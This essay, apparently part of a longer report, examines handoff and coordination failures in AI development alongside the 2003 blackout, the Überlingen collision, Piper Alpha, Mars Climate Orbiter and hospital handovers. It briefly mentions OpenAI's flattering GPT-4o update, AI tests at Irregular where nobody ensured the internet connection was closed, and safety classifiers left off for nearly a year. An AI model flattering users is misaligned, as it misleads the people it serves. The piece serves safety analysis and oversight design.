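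OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2024. A Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal reported that the company had invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing began. One unnamed person said, "We basically failed at the process." According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, the safety team had less than a week for testing. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the team but said the company had cut no corners. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result.

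David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, thinks the problem goes beyond individual launches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that the company releases products, waits for problems and then fixes them, which guarantees some failures. He considered staying to fight for a change of approach but thought the company's pace made that almost impossible.

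These critics are former employees or anonymous sources, and reporters seldom hear about warnings that executives acted on. Their accounts can't show how often OpenAI dismisses a concern, or whether a delay would have prevented the attacks. OpenAI has admitted that it was wrong to release the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. That admission is stronger evidence, because the company had no reason to exaggerate.

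### Remedies, measured and merely recommended

Closer contact between people whose work overlaps is the organisational remedy best supported by measurements, but the evidence is only a correlation found at two companies. The same correlation did not appear across 25 open-source projects.

A *boundary owner* is a named person responsible for a connection between components rather than for either component. The screening company could make one engineer responsible for everything between the model's score and the reviewers' queue. She would receive the firm's notices, run the 400 test messages after each release, and have the authority to move the cut-off or return to an older version. Iyer recommends such owners and would also give them authority to repair downstream effects that occurred before a rollback. Restoring the old scores would not recall the 305 harmful messages a day that had already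 reached users.

Nobody has measured how boundary owners affect AI systems. Iyer's result assumes that agent teams have no named owner for their boundaries, so it can't provide that measurement. When Iyer reversed the assumption, the main finding disappeared. Iyer acknowledges this and supports the assumption with one public incident for each type of failure. The incidents show that such failures happen, but not that an owner would have prevented them.

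Better documentation has similar support. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends that each level of a system have documents written in terms every role understands, with an owner who approves them and keeps them up to date. A shortage of engineers may make this hard. One participant said their team had four machine-learning scientists for every software engineer, so the engineers had little time to help. People at two of the organisations in Nahar and colleagues' study recommended announcing changes to data or infrastructure in advance, but the researchers did not compare results with and without the practice.

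A shared incident review would let the same people see every party's records. It might have resolved the differences between the accounts that Anthropic and Irregular wrote separately. This benefit is a reasonable expectation but hasn't been measured, and a review helps only after the first failure.

Authority to stop a release or a test is probably necessary, but the events at OpenAI suggest that it isn't enough unless the people who hold it also hear from those who know why the work should stop. The two employees who emailed executives were concerned but had no power to halt the tests. The on-call staff who let the cybersecurity evaluation continue after June's alert lacked the context that would have made the alert alarming.

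### The case against central control

Putting one group in charge of all changes would seem to solve the problem of many hands, but critics of central coordination point out that every change then has to wait. Suppose a review board can handle 45 changes a week and receives 40. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to decision:

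1 / (45 − 40) = 1/5 of a week, or one working day.

With 44 changes a week, only a tenth more, the average wait rises to a full week. Meanwhile, customers stay exposed to any fault that a waiting change would repair, and engineers have a reason to combine several changes into one or describe them as too minor for review.

The board could examine only risky changes, but somebody would first have to recognise them, and the invented firm's engineers thought they were making a routine repair.

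A central group is also a single point of failure. If it misjudges a change, nobody else may be looking, because everybody assumes the group has dealt with it. Informal coordination has a similar weakness because it can depend on a few people. At the storage company that Cataldo and Herbsleb studied, 18 of the 114 developers made half of all the changes. They became good at reaching the right people through chat and the task tracker, and the others never did. If a few of the 18 had left, the company would probably have lost much of its knowledge of who needed to talk to whom.

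According to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OpenAI dissolved its central Preparedness team, which had tracked catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. This could bring the checks closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave each group responsible only for its own part, with nobody responsible for how the parts fit together.

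Boundary owners are a compromise between these arrangements. They are close enough to the work to decide quickly, and a mistake by one of them affects one connection instead of the whole system. The screening company could start with the few connections where an unannounced change would do serious harm, and give each owner a deputy to read notices while the owner is away. But an owner employed by the screening company has no authority over the outside firm, so the firm would still need a reason to notify her of changes.

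## The same failures in other safety-critical fields

Electricity grids, air traffic control, oil platforms, space missions and hospitals also depend on people who look after different parts of a system and often answer to different managers. Official investigators have examined some of the worst failures in these fields using recordings, logs and witnesses from all the groups involved. Some of the remedies have been in use for decades, so there is some evidence of how well they last.

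### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada that were home to about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and some places there had no power for four days.

The blackout began in Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. Its control-room operators relied on a program that raised an alarm when a line failed or a voltage went out of range. At 14:14 the program stalled, but their screens didn't show that it had. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the program moved automatically to a backup server, still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Support staff knew the servers had failed and restarted them, but they didn't know that the alarms had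 stopped.

NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, partly blamed the operators in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). They had received no new alarms since 14:14, yet they took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the alarm program had failed. Because they didn't know about the failure, they couldn't ask neighbouring utilities or MISO, the organisation overseeing the regional grid, to watch Ohio's lines more closely. Even if they had known, no specific procedure required them to warn MISO.

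Starting at 15:05, three major lines touched trees and failed within about 40 minutes. Other grid operators phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no matching problems on their own screens. Soon after 16:00, the failures spread across the region.

The stalled program was only one cause of the blackout. BTW Media points out that planning, maintenance and coordination had also failed, and that the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. Because the program stalled, the operators lost the time to act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

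The first of the investigators' 46 recommendations was to replace the grid's voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones. Congress authorized this in 2005, and the first mandatory rules took effect in 2007. But a rule requiring grid operators to have a monitor that alerts them when their alarm program fails took effect only in 2018.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The Swiss company Skyguide was responsible for that airspace and managed it from a control centre in Zurich.

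Skyguide was redrawing the boundaries of its control sectors that night, so technicians put the radar into a fallback mode and disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Fallback mode removed the warning that normally appeared on a controller's screen when two aircraft were on course to pass too close. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, estimated in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that this warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, which would have left ample time to separate the aircraft.

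| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 | Technicians begin switching the radar to fallback mode |
| About 21:15 | The second controller on duty leaves to rest |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines go off |
| 21:33:24 | Equipment in Karlsruhe, Germany, warns controllers there of the conflict |
| 21:34:37 | Zurich's telephone lines come back |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
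| 21:34:56 | Equipment on the aircraft tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | An audible warning sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The technicians knew what they were disconnecting. The controller knew that the radar was in fallback mode and that he had to keep aircraft further apart, but not that the visual warning was off. There had been several chances to tell him:

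- A memorandum a week earlier mentioned fallback mode without explaining its effects, and left out the telephones.
- The controllers had a duty to read such notices, and ten minutes a day to do it, but neither of them read these.
- The outgoing supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms, because he considered the details the system manager's job. The system manager didn't explain them either.

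The Zurich centre's manual stated that neighbouring centres should be told about a telephone shutdown, but it made nobody responsible for telling them. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. When the lines came back, nobody told the Zurich controller. The BFU thinks this is very probably why he didn't react when the phone rang. Telling operators that equipment is working again can therefore matter as much as telling them about an outage.

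The controller was also working alone. Two controllers were on duty, but one usually rested when traffic was light, and management had tolerated this for years. He was working at two screens and guiding a late Airbus towards another airport. Extra staff were present to support the work, but nobody had explained their roles to him, and he assumed one of them was just another technician.

Skyguide had already had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close. The company responded by adding a distance scale to its radar screens, but it still let one controller work alone at night. On the night of the collision, the controller was alone and the scale was missing.

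The last failure was that the controller had no way of knowing what the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems had advised. He told the Tupolev to descend seven seconds before its system advised a climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed their system and also descended. BFU found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their systems. International rules were unclear about which instruction took priority, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to the controller.

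BFU recommended that pilots always follow the equipment's advice unless doing so is too dangerous, and that controllers also receive this advice automatically. It said the control centre should always have at least two controllers on active duty, a written maintenance procedure that sets out the operational effects of the work, a visible sign when the conflict warning is unavailable, and automatic rerouting of calls when the main telephones are off. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

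### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid consisting mainly of propane. One pump normally ran while the other stood by.

That day, workers removed the standby pump's relief valve for testing and closed the open pipe with a metal disc. The pump was also due for an overhaul, which hadn't started. Each job had its own permit, as the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) explains. The valve passed its test, but no lifting equipment was available to put it back. It was still off when the day shift ended at 18:00, according to SPE's *Process Safety*.

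Before the Piper Alpha disaster, the maintenance supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling operations staff how far the job had got. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* reports that staff discussed the pump but not the valve at the shift change, and that neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The pump and valve permits didn't refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

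When the running pump failed later that night, the control room staff knew only about the permit for the overhaul. Since nobody had begun that work, the standby pump seemed usable, and the night staff tried to start it. The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, concluded that as little as 30 kg of condensate had probably escaped around the disc in thirty seconds. The Loss Prevention Bulletin notes that little physical evidence remained and that none of the platform's senior managers survived, so this explanation is the most likely one but remains unproven.

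Some workers already knew that handovers were poor. One told investigators that it was surprising to find out some of the things that were going on.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that the government accepted them immediately. Operators now have to give the regulator a *safety case*, a written argument that they have identified and controlled the major hazards on an installation. The government also moved offshore safety from its energy department, which promoted production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

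### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 even though the mission's teams had a written interface contract that specified the right units. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory handled navigation.

The spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to slow its flywheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so a program on the ground recorded the size of the push in a file for the navigators. The contract required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so if a firing gave a push of 89 newton-seconds, the file recorded 20, and the navigators read this as 20 newton-seconds.

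NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes several chances to catch the error. For the first four months, formatting faults made the files unusable, so the navigators worked from emails about the timing of each firing. Within about a week of starting to use the corrected files in April 1999, they saw that the figures didn't fit the spacecraft's motion. They raised this by email instead of through the project's formal anomaly-reporting system. The spacecraft was also calculating the same changes in velocity in the correct units and sending them to Earth, but the navigators didn't find out until long after launch.

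A second change made the error worse. Sunlight pushing on the spacecraft's lopsided solar panel kept speeding up the flywheels. The original plan was to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel this effect, but engineers dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The thrusters then fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators aimed for it to pass 226 km above Mars. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km in the final week, and to 110 km an hour before arrival. The team discussed a last correction but had not prepared one. The spacecraft probably came within 57 km of the planet, below the 80 km it could survive. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, the laboratory's director blamed the loss on the failure to recognise and correct a simple error.

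NASA's investigators published their findings less than a month before another spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, was due to arrive. They recommended checking the units in all data the two organisations exchanged, meeting in person more often, and letting anyone take a concern as high as necessary. SpaceWar's *Process* (1999) reports that JPL appointed a senior manager, held daily calls and analysed how each coming stage could fail.

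NASA lost Mars Polar Lander despite checks for a different handoff failure in another part of the same programme. Investigators thought the lander's software had most likely registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as a touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had known that the sensors could give such false signals, but the requirement to ignore them had not passed properly into the software's specification, and the checks had not found this.

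### Handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, so researchers can measure the effect of a better procedure instead of waiting for a rare disaster. The best-known study is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014). It tested I-PASS, a structure for handovers whose letters stand for five parts:

- *Illness severity*: whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable.
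- *Patient summary*: the diagnosis, the course so far and the plan.
- *Action list*: what remains to be done, by whom and when.
- *Situation awareness and contingency planning*: what might go wrong and what to do about it.
- *Synthesis by receiver*: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

If a night doctor is told only that a child with asthma is "doing fine", she may not worry when the child's breathing gets faster at 3 am. With I-PASS, she should already know to watch for faster breathing and which treatment to start if it happens.

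The researchers introduced I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They trained junior doctors, observed handovers, gave feedback and ran a campaign to win staff over. They compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
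| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Preventable harm fell by about one case per 70 admissions. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no concurrent control group of hospitals that didn't introduce I-PASS, so some of the improvement could have come from other safety work going on at the time. This is less likely to explain all of the improvement because the hospitals started at different times, the comparison used the same months of the year, and the doctors who classified errors didn't know which period each case came from. Harm that a better handover couldn't have prevented also stayed about the same. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study can't separate the effect of the five-part structure from that of the training and attention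 that came with it.

Later results are mixed. Starmer and colleagues (2023) introduced the programme at 32 hospitals, where harm that doctors attributed to poor handovers fell by 47 per cent. That study also lacked a concurrent control group, and it relied on doctors' own reports.

Two other teams used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which units adopt a procedure one after another in random order, so those still waiting serve as a control group. Parent and colleagues (2018) tested a version of I-PASS in eight American intensive care units. Clinicians were unprepared for their shifts less often, but patients didn't leave intensive care or come off ventilators any sooner. Jorro-Barón and colleagues (2021) studied six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Handovers became more complete, but the rate of preventable harm was about 60 cases per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the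 programme.

These studies give good evidence that a structured handover passes on more information. The evidence that it reduces harm is weaker, because the study with the best result had no concurrent control group, and the trials that had one found no such benefit. Intensive care may offer less room for improvement, since staff there watch patients closely and may notice what a handover left out.

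### Four procedures and the evidence for them

A *permit to work* controls a temporary change, such as taking a valve off a pump. The person in charge of the plant describes the job and its hazards, shuts off the equipment and signs the permit. The workers then sign to accept it. The permit stays on display in the control room beside any others for the same equipment. If the work stops before it is complete, the permit is suspended and the equipment stays shut off. When the job is complete, the workers sign to confirm this, and an operator inspects the work before putting the equipment back into use. In many plants, each worker also fits a personal padlock to the switch, so nobody can start the machine until every worker has removed theirs.

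Piper Alpha had a permit system, but it failed because nobody linked the two permits for the same pump. A leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive cites a study that found similar weaknesses in small and medium-sized chemical factories. Two-thirds of the companies weren't checking their permit systems adequately, and more than a quarter of permits dealt poorly with handing the plant back after work finished.

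The screening company could issue a permit whenever somebody turns off a monitor. The permit would name the monitor and the person who turned it off, and it would stay on the shift lead's screen. The monitor would turn back on at a set time unless somebody renewed the permit. With such a permit, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers might not have stayed off its human-feedback traffic for almost a year.

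*Management of change* covers lasting changes. US rules for hazardous chemical plants, for example, require a company to record the technical reason for a change, its effects on safety, any new operating instructions and who authorised it. The company must also inform and train the affected workers before starting the changed equipment. The rules exempt a *replacement in kind*, a new part that meets the same specification as the old one.

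That exemption is necessary because every new bolt would otherwise need a review, but it works only if the specification covers everything that matters. The outside firm's engineers would probably have called their recalibrated scores a replacement in kind, since the scores were still numbers between 0 and 1. Policies can also go unused. About eight months before the Überlingen collision, Skyguide adopted a policy of regularly assessing the safety of changes to its systems, but nobody assessed the sector work.

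In a *read-back*, the receiver of a spoken message repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. In a study of hospital laboratories, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) recorded 822 phone calls in which staff reported test results and asked the listener to repeat them. The read-backs exposed 29 errors (3.5 per cent), which the staff then corrected.

Read-back can show that a message arrived intact, but not that its content was right. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged the instruction to descend, which probably reassured the controller. He saw the aircraft begin to descend and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

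An *alarm-failure alert* tells people that a warning system has stopped. It usually relies on a heartbeat from the warning system, and it has to reach the people who depend on the warnings. In 2003 FirstEnergy's support staff knew that the servers had failed, but the operators needed to know that the alarms had stopped. At Überlingen, a sign reading "conflict warning off" on the controller's screen, visible when he needed it, could have made up for the failures of the memorandum, the briefing and the handover.

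There is much less evidence for permits and management of change than for read-back and structured handovers. The case for them comes mainly from accidents in which they were missing or failed. Investigators seldom look at plants that had equally poor permits but didn't explode, so these cases can't show how much the risk falls when a company follows the procedures well. It is still reasonable to keep a procedure that would have stopped the night staff at Piper Alpha from starting the pump.

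### How procedures decay

People can also stop following a procedure that works. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer who studies organisations, described how this contributed to the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994 in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). The fighters' radios and confusion over who was tracking the helicopters played a part, but several groups had also gradually stopped following the written rules without the others knowing.

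The rules required fighters to search the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it. Army helicopters often went in earlier, because their crews had people to transport and nothing had gone wrong. The F-15 pilots still expected to be first, and the schedule they carried didn't list the Black Hawks. The helicopters also kept using the radio frequency and identification code for flights outside the zone, so the fighters' equipment got no match when it checked for the code that friendly aircraft were supposed to send inside it.

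Snook calls this *practical drift*. Planners write rules for situations where several groups depend closely on each other. On most days the groups hardly affect each other, so the rules seem wasteful, and each group finds a quicker way of working while assuming the others still follow the rules. The shortcuts do no harm until the groups depend on each other again, and then nobody behaves as the others expect.

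Experience makes the shortcuts look safe. Suppose skipping a check causes an accident once in 1,000 shifts. A crew that works 200 shifts a year and always skips it has a chance of

(1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent,

of getting through the year without an accident. Most crews would conclude that the check was pointless. But 50 such crews would have about ten accidents a year between them. Only somebody who collected reports from all the crews could see the danger.

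The night shifts in Zurich fit this description. For years, traffic was light and the equipment worked, so one controller could manage alone. On the night of the maintenance, the controller needed a colleague but was working alone, although the rota still listed a second controller.

Snook's account is persuasive, but he built it from a single accident whose outcome he knew. Groups also depart from rules for good reason, and nobody investigates the shortcuts that do no harm. He warns against responding to every accident with stricter rules, because stricter rules seem even more wasteful on ordinary days and people soon start to drift from them too. A better response is to compare what people do with what the rules require, and then either bring the practice back in line with the rule or change the rule and tell the other groups.

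### How far the comparison holds

AI systems share hidden degradation and divided responsibility with all these cases. Degradation was hidden from FirstEnergy's operators, who took a quiet screen for good news, and from the screening company's reviewers, who did the same with a shorter queue. Responsibility was divided at Überlingen, where the supervisor left the briefing to the system manager, and in Irregular's tests, where nobody made sure the internet connection was closed.

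Changes to software can be far more frequent than the sector work at Skyguide, which was planned days ahead, with ten technicians scheduled for about six hours. Before its outage, Cloudflare built a new feature file every five minutes, or 288 a day. If each file needed a permit that took ten minutes to complete, the permits would take 48 hours of work a day. Automatic checks have to cover such routine changes. Permits could still work for rarer changes that a person decides on, such as Cloudflare's change to its database permissions or a test environment's connection to the internet. A permit can also be harder to ignore in software than it was on Piper Alpha, because the program that installs a change can be designed not to run without one.

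A learned component's behaviour is also much harder to specify than whether a relief valve is in place or whether a file uses newton-seconds or pound-seconds. Units are easy to specify, so NASA's investigators could recommend an audit of them and expect it to find every such error. No similar audit can list everything a retrained model will do differently. Hospital handovers may be a better guide than permits, because a doctor can't fully specify a patient's condition either. Under I-PASS, doctors pass on what might go wrong and what to do about it. A model's maintainers could do the same by naming the kinds of case they are least sure about and the old version to return to if those cases go badly.

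Identical copies of a system can fail together, as FirstEnergy found when its alarm program stalled on both servers. By contrast, Karlsruhe's separate equipment detected the conflict that Zurich's controller had missed, and only the missing telephone line kept the warning from reaching him. If 50 companies rent the same hosted model, a bad update can affect them all at once, and a second company using that model is little help as a check on the first. This problem is more common with AI than in older fields because one provider can replace the model behind thousands of systems in minutes.

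The largest difference is who investigates. BFU obtained flight recordings from both aircraft, as well as radar and telephone records from the ground, and interviewed the controller four times. German law limits such investigations to preventing future accidents and excludes assigning blame, so witnesses have less reason to withhold information. BFU then addressed recommendations to the Swiss, Russian and American aviation authorities and to the UN's civil aviation agency.

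No investigator has comparable powers over AI incidents that involve several companies. After the tests at Irregular, each company examined its own part and published its own account, and outsiders still don't know how many incidents there were. METR's inquiry is the closest equivalent, but it covers only Anthropic and depends on Anthropic's consent.

Someone investigating an AI incident would have an advantage over BFU, which could not repeat the flights with the same crews. If the companies kept the model version, prompts and network settings, the investigator could rerun the incident hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. Anthropic has done this with its own models, but nobody outside a company can require it to keep those records or hand them over.
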